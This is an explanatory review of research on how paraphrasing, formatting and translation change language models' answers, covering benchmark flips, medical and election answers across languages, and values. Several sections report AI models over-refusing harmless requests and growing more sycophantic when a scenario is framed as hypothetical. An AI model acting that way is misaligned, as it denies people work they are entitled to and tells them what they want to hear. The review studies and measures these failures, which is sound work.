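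Model-written paraphrases could also make a test too easy. *Brittlebench* notes that they may standardise a question's language, whereas real users make mistakes and leave things out.

### How a stable average hides flips

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, first in their original wording and then reworded.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 58 | 12 | 70 |
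| Wrong before | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, then answers them again with different wording. Its accuracy is 70% both times, but 24 answers flipped, 12 from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. In general, if b answers go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, accuracy changes by c − b percentage points while b + c answers flip. A reader can't tell from the two accuracies alone how many answers flipped.

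Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a very similar pattern with simple puzzles about people standing in a line. Each puzzle listed facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether one person was in front of another. A second version reworded some facts ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffled their order, which doesn't change the correct answer. GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original versions and 72% on the second versions. Of 1,800 pairs, it answered only the original correctly in 278 and only the second version correctly in 314, so about a third of its answers changed while its accuracy moved by 2 points.

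Many of those flips probably came from guessing. A model that could solve 42% of the puzzles and guessed "yes" or "no" on the rest would score 71% and flip on 29% of pairs, which is close to the observed results. Jiang and Zhai also used the providers' default sampling, so some answers would have flipped with no change in wording. The flips are still informative because they suggest that a model scoring 71% may have solved only about 42% of the puzzles and guessed on the rest.

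The wording also affected which model scored best. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" in the same puzzles, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93% to 71%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81% to 86%. With the new words, GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the original puzzles, although "yes" was correct for only half of them.

Faghih and colleagues also found flips in open questions, where lucky guesses are rarer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy differed by only 0.1 points between the original wordings and the majority answers over all wordings, but the label changed for 14% of questions. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and declining to answer, which does not affect accuracy. On school mathematics problems, the label changed for 3%.

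Faghih and colleagues found that rewording benchmark questions turned many wrong answers into right ones, as well as right answers into wrong ones. Memorising the published questions therefore cannot be the only reason models do well on benchmarks, since the changes should then mostly be from right to wrong.

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it changed 8–23% of the answers. A hospital that checked only accuracy would not see that a patient's diagnosis might depend on how a doctor phrased the question.

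### Does reasoning make answers steadier?

More reasoning greatly reduced the flips in Jiang and Zhai's puzzles. With no reasoning, GPT-5.4 got both versions right or both wrong in 79% of pairs. This rose to 96% with low reasoning effort and 99% with high, for puzzles of up to 1,024 people. But with 2,048 people, the model at high effort solved 94% of the original versions and 65% of the rewritten ones. Faghih and colleagues also found that reasoning made the Qwen 3 models more consistent, though many flips remained.

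Reasoning seems to help less with typing errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 points in its thinking mode, the largest drop of any leading system tested, although its accuracy on clean text was almost the same with and without thinking. The samples were small, at 100 questions. *Brittlebench* found a slight benefit for Claude Opus 4.5, whose average loss from errors in words fell from 2.8 points to 2.4 when it reasoned step by step. A possible explanation is that reasoning helps a model work through an awkward sentence but not recover a word it misread at the start.

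### Opinions

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so researchers can measure only whether a model answers them consistently. In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) wrote 200 questions on technology, public policy, work and education with the help of GPT-4o-mini, and produced five paraphrases of each. They told five models to answer only "Yes", "No" or "Neither", and set the temperature to 0.

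The consistency rate is the share of answers that match the majority answer to the same question. It was about 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, slightly lower for Gemini 2.0 Flash and about 90% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored lower. This measure makes models look steadier than they are, because at least three of five yes-or-no answers always match the majority. A model could score 90% even if one of the five paraphrases got a different answer on half of the questions.

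The models differ much more on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between answers to the original and paraphrased questions, corrected for chance. Kappa was 0.67 for Claude, 0.64 for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and 0.31 for both Llama and GPT-3.5. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If a model answers "Yes" to 90% of questions and "No" to the rest, regardless of their content, its answers will match 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Observed agreement of 88% then gives a kappa of only 0.33.

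GPT-3.5 and Llama may have had such a habit, since their answers matched 93% of the time. Claude agreed with the other models on only 33–48% of prompts, so a model can give fairly consistent opinions and still differ sharply from its competitors. All five models are now old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

Some of the disagreement is reasonable. In Alhetelah and Ahmad's printed example, the original question asks whether higher education should be free for students. One paraphrase asks about support for publicly funded college for all citizens, and another asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone who favours public grants alongside modest fees could consistently answer "No" to the original and "Yes" to both paraphrases. Only one of the two authors checked the paraphrases.

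### Refusals of harmless requests

The usual measure of over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. It does not show whether the model treats different wordings of the same request alike. Suppose there are 100 harmless requests, each in six wordings, and two models each refuse 30 of the 600 prompts. The first refuses all six wordings of five requests, while the second refuses one wording each of 30 requests. Both have an over-refusal rate of 5%, but only the second is inconsistent across wordings. Its users can't predict which wording will be refused, and its developer has no particular topic to correct.

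Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *When Safety Blocks Sense*, call this problem "semantic confusion". They took 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, generated five variants of each and kept those that passed automatic checks, for a total of about 10,000 prompts. For every prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it had accepted. They then compared the refused prompt with each of the five in three ways:

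- how much the model's numerical representations of the words differ (weight 0.4)
- how much the probabilities that the model gives to the words differ (weight 0.1)
- how much the model's overall uncertainty about the text differs (weight 0.5).

A prompt's Confusion Index is the weighted score averaged over its five neighbours. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75. Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index, which shows whether the problem is widespread or concentrated in a few places.

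| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Average index | Confusion Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, but their Confusion Rates differ by a factor of 100. Anonto and colleagues conclude that a model can refuse rarely and still have an erratic boundary between what it accepts and what it refuses.

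The conclusion is sound, as the example of the 600 prompts shows, but the factor of 100 depends heavily on the cut-off. The models' average scores range from 0.67 to 0.75, at or just below the 0.75 cut-off, so small differences in the average produce large differences in the rate. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.70 would give rates of about 83% for Mistral and 19% for Qwen, so Mistral would still look worse, but only by a factor of about four.

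The index also measures how differently a model processes two similar prompts, which is only indirect evidence that the model should have made the same decision on both. A simpler measure would be the share of requests that a model accepted in some wordings and refused in others.

Anonto and colleagues also report that a larger share of refusals were confused when the paraphrase was low-risk and close to the original wording (59%) than when its wording was riskier (28%). This would mean models are most erratic where they have the least reason to refuse, but the percentages come from only about 32 and 18 refusals, respectively.

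Ordinary requests for advice show a larger effect. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked models to recommend local businesses and professionals, using several phrasings. In one set-up, models never refused when asked for a list, but when asked for advice or for someone to trust, they refused 64–84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. These differences are too large to be random noise. Some extra caution may be justified, though, because naming a trustworthy doctor involves vouching for that person in a way that listing doctors does not.

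### Tests of honesty and flattery

Alignment evaluations test how a model behaves, such as whether it is honest, rather than what it can do. Researchers have checked whether wording affects their results much less often than they have for tests of ability. In mid-2026, a small team in an AI safety training programme tried 26 variations of wording on 14 models, ranging from typos and formatting to changes in tone, sentiment and framing. The team used one test of honesty, one of attempts to persuade the user, and one of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

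Presenting a situation as hypothetical had the clearest effect, consistently making models more sycophantic. Overall, changes of tone and framing did not matter more than typos, and more capable models were not steadier, although the team had expected both. Less capable models did change the most, but a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend.

The team repeated each original prompt 20 times to measure how much scores vary when the wording stays the same. In the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost all models' scores by more than repetition did, but the evidence from the other two tests was weaker. Each test used only two or three original prompts, so the results may not apply to other prompts. Making a question hypothetical also changes what it asks slightly, because the answer no longer has consequences for anyone.

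### Is the sensitivity real?

The main objection to this research is that many models answered equally well under every wording, but researchers scored the answers incorrectly. *Flaw or Artifact?* makes this case with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates. A common scoring method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, without reading its written answer. Other methods search the written answer for a fixed pattern, so a model can lose the point for writing the correct option in an unexpected form.

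With the first method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a Gemini model compared the answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Careful rules can work equally well. On mathematics problems, software that recognises equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the Gemini model's.

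People also marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong across the 12 templates. *Flaw or Artifact?* presents this as evidence of stability, which is fair because agreement across all 12 answers is a demanding standard. It is also fair to point out that the other 27% of questions got a mix of right and wrong answers, even with human marking.

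Models used as judges are also sensitive to wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions for five judge models. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which also corrects for chance. It was 0.89 when they repeated identical instructions and averaged 0.40 across five wordings in their detailed results, though the paper gives a figure as low as 0.24 elsewhere. Ten people given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

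This weakens any result that depends on one wording of a judge's instructions, especially for matters of taste. It weakens the results of *Flaw or Artifact?* less, because that paper compared answers with known solutions, kept the judge's instructions the same across templates and found that human markers closely agreed with the judge.

The other half of the objection is that some rewordings change a prompt's meaning, tone or apparent intent, so a different answer is correct. Faghih and colleagues tested this by keeping only the paraphrases of the school mathematics problems that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 classified as equivalent. The share of problems whose result changed fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5. Faulty paraphrases may therefore have caused a third to a half of the changed results in the two stronger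 models, but hardly any in GPT-3.5.

### Which findings survive the objection?

Reports that formatting alone changes accuracy by tens of percentage points are the least reliable, at least for models trained to follow instructions. Such a large change may come from the scoring, which is worth checking first. The synonym results on MMLU are also a doubtful measure of harmless rewording, because the synonyms replaced technical terms.

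The evidence is strongest that individual answers flip even when the average score stays stable. The answers to Jiang and Zhai's puzzles were a plain "yes" or "no", which leaves little room for scoring errors, and the two versions of each puzzle were logically equivalent. Faghih and colleagues accepted a label for a factual answer only when at least three of four judges agreed, and their main result held under a stricter check of the paraphrases. For strong models on easy problems, though, the remaining flip rate is only 1–2%.

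The evidence on refusals is weaker, although refusals matter more for safety. Anonto and colleagues identified refusals by phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", so a helpful answer that opened with an apology could count as a refusal. Some of their paraphrases also used harsher keywords, which makes the results less certain. Models very likely refuse some harmless wordings and accept others that mean the same, but we can't tell from these data how often this happens. A better estimate would need paraphrases that people had checked for intent, several runs of each prompt, and judges who read the whole answer.

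## Are facts and refusals the same in every language?

Translating a question can affect the answer more than paraphrasing it, because translation changes every word. The leading models now lose only a few points of accuracy on medical questions in languages such as Swahili and Zulu, while many open models lose 20 points or more in Zulu. But in June 2026, even the best of six models gave American voters fewer complete answers in Spanish than in English. The evidence on refusals is weaker, because the widest comparison of languages used older models, and developers' own safety tests cover few languages.

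If a parent asks in Zulu how much paracetamol a child can safely take, a system might give the wrong dose, which is wrong information, or decline to answer, which is over-refusal. A third failure is harmful compliance, such as explaining in Zulu how to forge a prescription when the same system would refuse in English. Researchers need a reference answer to detect wrong information, but for the other two failures they need a rule about which requests the system should refuse. A study that checks only whether answers match across languages can't tell the three apart.

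### Medical questions in nine languages

*HealMed* (2026) compares 14 models on 1,000 medical examples in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Some are multiple-choice questions, some ask whether one clinical statement follows from another, and some need a written answer. Two medical experts checked every translation and corrected it where necessary.

Of the 14 models tested, the five commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, were the most accurate and varied least between languages. On questions with a fixed answer, their average accuracy was 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages.

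| Language | Average loss of accuracy compared with English |
|---|---|
| German, Spanish, Portuguese | 2.1–3.8 points |
| Thai | 5.9 points |
| Japanese | 6.1 points |
| Chinese | 6.5 points |
| Swahili | 15.4 points |
| Zulu | 28.9 points |

Researchers often call a language low-resource if little digital text or labelled data exists in it for training models. *HealMed* puts Thai in its lower-resource group, but models did about as well in Thai as in Japanese and Chinese. The label is therefore only a rough guide to where a model will fail.

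Overall accuracy doesn't reliably predict the gap between languages either. Two open models, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B, averaged about 65% across the nine languages, but Qwen's accuracy was 26.8 points lower in the lower-resource group, while Gemma's was 9.7 points lower. The three specialised medical models still had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points despite their extra medical training.

A model acting as judge scored the written answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones. But across the ten models that took this part of the test, 16.6% of answers in Swahili and 22.5% in Zulu scored 2 or lower for safety. Almost a third of the Zulu answers were in the wrong language or mixed languages.

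Translation errors could explain some of the smaller gaps. *HealMed* also tested the models on the uncorrected machine translations. The experts' corrections raised or lowered a model's accuracy on a set of questions by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. These changes are about as large as the commercial models' gap, although they partly cancel out when averaged over several sets. A gap of a few points on a machine-translated test is therefore weak evidence that a strong model is less accurate in that language. A loss of 29 points in Zulu is much too large for translation errors to explain, especially as it appeared in the corrected version.

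### Elections and incomplete answers

A voter in Ohio faces the same rules whether she asks about them in English or Spanish, so the content of the answer should not differ. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the non-profit Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested six models on voting in ten US states. The researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions for each state, such as whether a person can vote by mail, and let the models search the web. They compiled complete answers from official sources. A model then flagged possible errors in the responses, and seven analysts made the final decisions.

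Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Every model did worse in Spanish.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 20 points or more |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 24 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 23 points |

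Nearly two-thirds of the overall drop came from answers that were accurate but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of casting a provisional ballot without the required identification. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Outdated or false answers were also more common in Spanish (18%) than in English (12%). Some Spanish answers confused polling places with county election offices because of overly literal translation.

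An omission that makes a voter miss a deadline can do as much damage as a false statement. It is also harder to notice, because nothing in the answer is wrong.

The language gap almost disappeared when the question contained a false or misleading claim. The models rejected such claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. This may be because a model can reject a famous claim about election fraud by repeating one widely published fact, but needs several current local rules to answer a question about postal voting completely. The models did worse in both languages on vaguer claims, such as those about ballot harvesting (collecting and returning other people's ballots).

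de la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once in each language, so they had no noise baseline. With 900 answers to the ordinary questions in each language, chance is very unlikely to explain a 16-point gap. But each model gave only 150 of those answers, and GPT-5.5's drop amounts to 11 answers, which repeated runs could change noticeably. The team also reached five of the six models through developers' interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps. And it chose states whose rules had recently changed or caused controversy, so the scores probably look worse than a national average would.

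An earlier comparison of health answers in English, German, Turkish and Chinese also found missing and conflicting details. *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (2025) divided each answer into parts, such as benefits, evidence and advice to see a professional. Advice to see a professional was mostly consistent. But among answers about digestive, endocrine and metabolic diseases that referred to guidelines or evidence, an average of 72% had inconsistencies. Turkish answers left out some parts.

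That comparison did not establish which answers were correct. Some of the disagreement may be fair adaptation to local practice, since treatment for some conditions, including depression, can vary between the places where people speak these languages. Such adaptation could not plausibly justify two different answers about voting in Ohio.

### What does 12.8% agreement mean?

The 12.8% figure comes from *IndicSafe*, in which Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested 500 prompts in each of 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Urdu and Odia. The prompts ranged from requests for violent instructions and claims of caste superiority to harmless questions about the capital of Kerala. Ten models answered them, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and small models from Mistral and Qwen. GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

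A model's answers to a prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This can happen even if switching from one language to another seldom changes the label.

If each translation gets the same label as the English version 85% of the time, independently of the other translations, the chance that all n translations match is 0.85ⁿ.

| Number of translations | Chance that all match the English label |
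|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 12 | 14% |

A match rate of 85% in each of 12 languages would produce almost the same agreement rate as *IndicSafe* reports. The agreement rate also falls as researchers add languages, even if the model behaves no worse in the new ones, so a 12-language test and a 3-language test are not comparable on this measure.

Real prompts vary in difficulty, which changes the calculation. Suppose 12.8% of prompts are so clear that every language always matches, while on the rest each language matches only half the time. The chance that all 12 match is still about 12.8%, but the average match rate is only 56%. The 12.8% figure could therefore reflect a modest language effect or a very large one. *IndicSafe*'s looser consistency scores for individual models average 69%, which lies between the two.

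Some of the disagreement also comes from the labels. GPT-4o's instructions defined "safe" to include appropriate refusals, even though "refusal" was a separate label. In the published Kannada examples, an answer that discouraged arson was labeled "safe", while one that declined to teach shoplifting was labeled "refusal". If a model refused the same harmful request in two languages and was labeled "safe" in one and "refusal" in the other, the study would record a disagreement even though the model had behaved correctly both times.

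The "unsafe" label covered both factual errors and compliance with harmful requests. The "ambiguous" label could mean that an answer was incomplete, and the study limited answers to 200 tokens. One Kannada answer received this label because it stopped before taking a clear position.

### Errors by judges and translators

The judge, GPT-4o, also made mistakes. In a sample of 400 answers, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found 33 unsafe answers that it had labelled safe and 15 harmless ones that it had labelled unsafe, an error rate of 12%. If errors were independent between languages, a model that behaved identically in all 12 languages would receive 12 correct labels only 22% of the time (0.88¹² ≈ 0.22). The true effect is probably smaller, because a judge is likely to repeat a mistake when the same content appears in another language. Still, an error rate this high could account for a large part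 of the disagreement.

A judge can also create a false difference between two languages if it is less reliable in one of them. Agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64 across prompt categories but ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a wider test, where models acting as judges in 28 languages had difficulty recognising harm that depended on context, such as subtle bias.

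Translation adds a smaller amount. Reviewers replaced about 4% of the *IndicSafe* translations they checked. If the unchecked ones were equally faulty, about 38% of prompts would have at least one bad translation among the 12 (1 − 0.96¹² ≈ 0.39, or 0.38 using the unrounded replacement rate). Many of these faults would not change the label, but any that did could change the result of a measure that requires unanimity.

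The results for each language are more informative, because random errors largely cancel out over 500 prompts. For a typical model, chance alone would give the share of safe answers a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across languages, but the actual figure was between 4 and 14 points, depending on the model. Hindi and Marathi had relatively high shares of safe answers, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous answers.

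Some models also clearly over-refused. The small Mistral model refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, and Llama 4 refused 23.2% in Telugu. Grok-3 and GPT-4o mini refused the fewest. Over-refusal harms a Telugu speaker who can't get an answer to an ordinary question, even if the system looks very cautious on a safety test.

### Questions that children ask

Sometimes a safe answer must do more than avoid harmful content. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, on subjects such as bullying, health, sex and online privacy. GPT-5.5 translated them into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu, and a native speaker of each language assessed the translations. Thirteen models answered the questions, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities including safe content, age-appropriate language,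 emotional support and sensible boundaries.

Urdu answers scored significantly lower than those in the other three languages, while Hindi answers did not differ significantly from English ones, even though everyday spoken Hindi and Urdu are very similar and are written in different scripts. Small Llama and Qwen models did especially poorly in Urdu, but several stronger models scored at least as well in Urdu as in English.

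A low score seldom meant that the model had helped with something dangerous. Among the English answers, 88% had explanations poorly suited to a child and 80% did too little to protect one. The questions gave no sign that a child was asking, so the models had little reason to write for one. When Arif and colleagues told the models the user's age, the English scores rose by an average of 1.67 points.

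The study compared languages only when the user's age was not stated. The Urdu results therefore apply best to a child using a general assistant that has no information about the user's age. A product designed for children would normally supply that information, which might make the gap larger or smaller.

A count of refusals can be misleading. In English, 84% of answers to questions about self-harm and mental health were refusals that didn't give enough guidance. An ordinary safety test might count these refusals as successes, but a distressed child who receives only a refusal still needs help.

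### Harmful requests and the leading models

Even when users had no bad intentions, older models gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, according to a 2024 study cited in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) and *Differences in Safety Risks across Languages in Health-Relevant Queries* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) also report weaker safeguards in some languages, though their evidence comes largely from adversarial prompts.

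For current models, the main evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers plain requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, across 16 areas of the company's usage policy. The company tested the model with and without the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer service. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company adds to each conversation. These results are for Fable 5.1 without the extra filters that run on the live service.

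| Setting | Harmful requests that received a harmless response | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 94.67% | 0% |
| With the claude.ai system prompt | 99.53% | 0.34% |

These figures combine all seven languages, so they could hide a weak one. If we assume that each language had the same number of prompts, we can calculate the worst case. With the system prompt, 0.47% of responses to harmful requests were failures. If every failure had occurred in one language, its failure rate would have been 7 × 0.47%, or about 3.3%. By the same reasoning, over-refusal was at most about 2.4% in any one language. So on claude.ai, all seven languages were fairly safe by this test.

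Without the system prompt, we can learn much less from the average. The overall failure rate was 5.33%, so the rate in one language could in principle have been as high as 37%. That is unlikely, because Anthropic traced most of the decline from the previous model to requests about illegal substances. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed minimal differences between the same seven languages, according to a third-party summary of its April 2026 system card, *Section 8*. Companies that build products on the newer model with their own system prompts would still benefit from separate figures for each language.

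The seven languages include Hindi but not Urdu, Odia, Swahili, Zulu or Yoruba. *HealMed* provides some direct evidence on over-refusal in Swahili and Zulu, from 400 medical questions per language that needed a written answer. The older GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash refused none in any of the three languages. This is encouraging for ordinary medical questions, but it can't show whether the newer models refuse harmful requests as well in Swahili and Zulu as in English.

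### Where the gap remains

The gap has narrowed most in the strongest models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists scores on tests of ability, not safety, for four Claude models, all at the highest reasoning effort.

| Language | Highest-scoring model | Lowest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 87.0% |

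Yoruba is only 1 point behind German in the highest-scoring model but more than 10 points behind in the lowest-scoring one. The remaining gap therefore mostly affects people who use smaller or cheaper models, as the open models' results in Swahili and Zulu also suggest.

Spanish looks well served in one study and poorly served in another. The 14 models in *HealMed* lost less than 4 points on average in Spanish, while ISD's six models lost 16. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to pick the right option, but a voter needs it to mention the deadline without being asked. A company could therefore find almost no language gap on an exam while its model still gives Spanish-speaking users worse advice.

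## Do models express different values in different languages?

Models express somewhat different values in different languages, but no language shifts every answer in the same direction, and the wording of a question can matter more than its language. Advice on whether to leave a job to care for an ageing father has to favour some considerations over others, whereas an answer about a voting deadline is right or wrong. Researchers call the considerations an answer favours, such as family duty or independence, the values it expresses. The term describes the text and doesn't imply that the model believes anything.

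### What Claude's users see

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 real conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task. The researchers drew equal numbers of conversations from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and from the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, or about 5,000 for each pair of model and language. An earlier Anthropic study had found 3,307 values in Claude's responses, and the researchers sorted these by hand into 339 groups.

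Claude labelled each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation. The researchers then used a statistical method to find which values tend to appear together. For example, responses that express warmth often express encouragement too, but less often accuracy. The method produced four axes, and each conversation has a position on all four.

| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages nearest each end |
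|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation; harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth or rigor | Encouragement; accuracy | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance; compliance | English; Arabic |
| Candor or execution | Intellectual honesty; results | Dutch; Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most between languages on two axes, warmth versus rigor and candor versus execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed people's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. This matters more if the Hindi speaker gets praise instead of criticism than if they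 get both. A position on the warmth-rigor axis doesn't show which happened, because one response can express both warmth and rigor.

People may also use Claude for different purposes in different languages. If Hindi speakers asked for emotional support more often, Claude would look warmer in Hindi even if it treated each kind of request the same way in every language. The researchers therefore controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

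These controls can't make the requests identical. Two users may both ask for feedback on a business plan, but one plan may be much better than the other. The users may also differ in age, profession or writing style, and Anthropic lists such signals as possible further causes of the variation. In an experiment, a researcher can send the same request in both languages. But real conversations show what people ask in their own words, and how Claude answers when it doesn't have to choose from a list. The study is therefore good evidence that users of different languages have different experiences, but weaker evidence that language alone is the cause.

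The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values, though any four axes would capture just about 1% if the 339 values were unrelated and equally variable. Two languages could therefore match on all four axes and still differ on a value that matters to users, such as respect for parents.

A more serious limit is that Claude did the labelling. It might count a routine polite phrase in Hindi as warmth, which would create a difference that users don't experience. Anthropic points out that the results for the three models match what users and staff say about them, such as that Opus 4.7 hedges more. This gives some support to comparisons between models, but it doesn't test whether the labels mean the same thing in Hindi and Russian.

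The differences between models were also small compared with the differences between conversations. The largest difference was on deference or caution, where Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 were 0.38 standard deviations apart. If positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, versus 50% if the models were the same.

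### The same vote in four languages

Switzerland publishes an official booklet on every national referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) used these booklets to put 48 referendums from 2021 to 2026 to nine leading models. Each model read the booklet's short summary and had to answer yes or no, at temperature 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the German questions, which left eight models to compare.

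| Model | Yes in German | Yes in Romansh | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 46% | 48% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 48% | 46% | 50% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 46% | 52% | 51% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 13% | 17% | 10% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 58% | 60% | 56% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 54% | 50% | 40% | 77.1% |
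| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 58% | 54% | 94% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 82% | 19% | 38% | 50.0% |

Mistral seems to oppose most proposals in German (17% yes answers) and support most of them in Romansh (82%). But it refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% comes from only about 28 answers, of which about 23 were yes. If every refusal had been a no, the Romansh figure would have been about 48%, still far above the German one, so refusals could explain only part of the gap.

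Refusals distort Mistral's consistency score in the other direction. Barmettler left them out, so for about 20 of the referendums the score compares at most three languages. A Romansh answer could have broken an agreement among the other three but not created one, so Mistral's score would have been 50.0% at most if it had answered everything. The score can also count a referendum as consistent when a German speaker gets an answer and a Romansh speaker gets a refusal, a difference that matters to users.

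Qwen and Grok have the same score, but Qwen's is more impressive because Grok voted no at least 83% of the time in every language. If each model had voted at random at its actual rates in each language, all four answers would have matched on 61% of the votes for Grok but only 12% for Qwen.

GPT-5.4's consistency may come partly from memory. It matched the public's actual decision on 97.9% of the votes, and a model that recalls a result can repeat it in any language. Barmettler checked for this by comparing votes held before and after models came out, and found no significant difference. But few votes came after any model's release, and GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, when the series of votes ended. Users got the same answer in all four languages, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would weigh a new proposal the same way in each.

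The differences did not resemble those between Swiss voters either. German-speaking and French-speaking cantons often vote differently, but the models' German and French answers did not diverge on the same referendums. The test covered only 48 referendums, so it could have missed a moderate link.

### Some questions divide languages and others do not

Labat and colleagues surveyed models' values in eight European languages to test whether a model behaves like one multilingual person or like several people who each speak one language. They put each question to a model in 5,760 versions, combining the eight languages with 120 orders of the answer options, two kinds of option label, and three ways of ending the prompt.

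How much the answers varied by language depended on the question. In all eight languages, each of the seven most consistent models mostly disagreed that employers should favour men over women. In almost every case, they also agreed that homosexual couples make equally good parents. Answers differed most between languages on questions about work and family, such as whether people have a duty to have children or to care for ailing parents. When asked whether work should come before leisure, Llama 3.1 70B mostly agreed in two languages, was neutral in three and disagreed in three.

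Labat and colleagues also measured how much knowing the language of a question helps predict the answer. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average uncertainty about an answer was 0.84 bits. Knowing the language reduced it by 0.19 bits, and knowing the order of the options reduced it by 0.21 bits, although the order has nothing to do with values. Language was more informative than order after a correction for there being 120 orders and only eight languages. These were older open models, but the comparison shows how much a meaningless change can affect answers.

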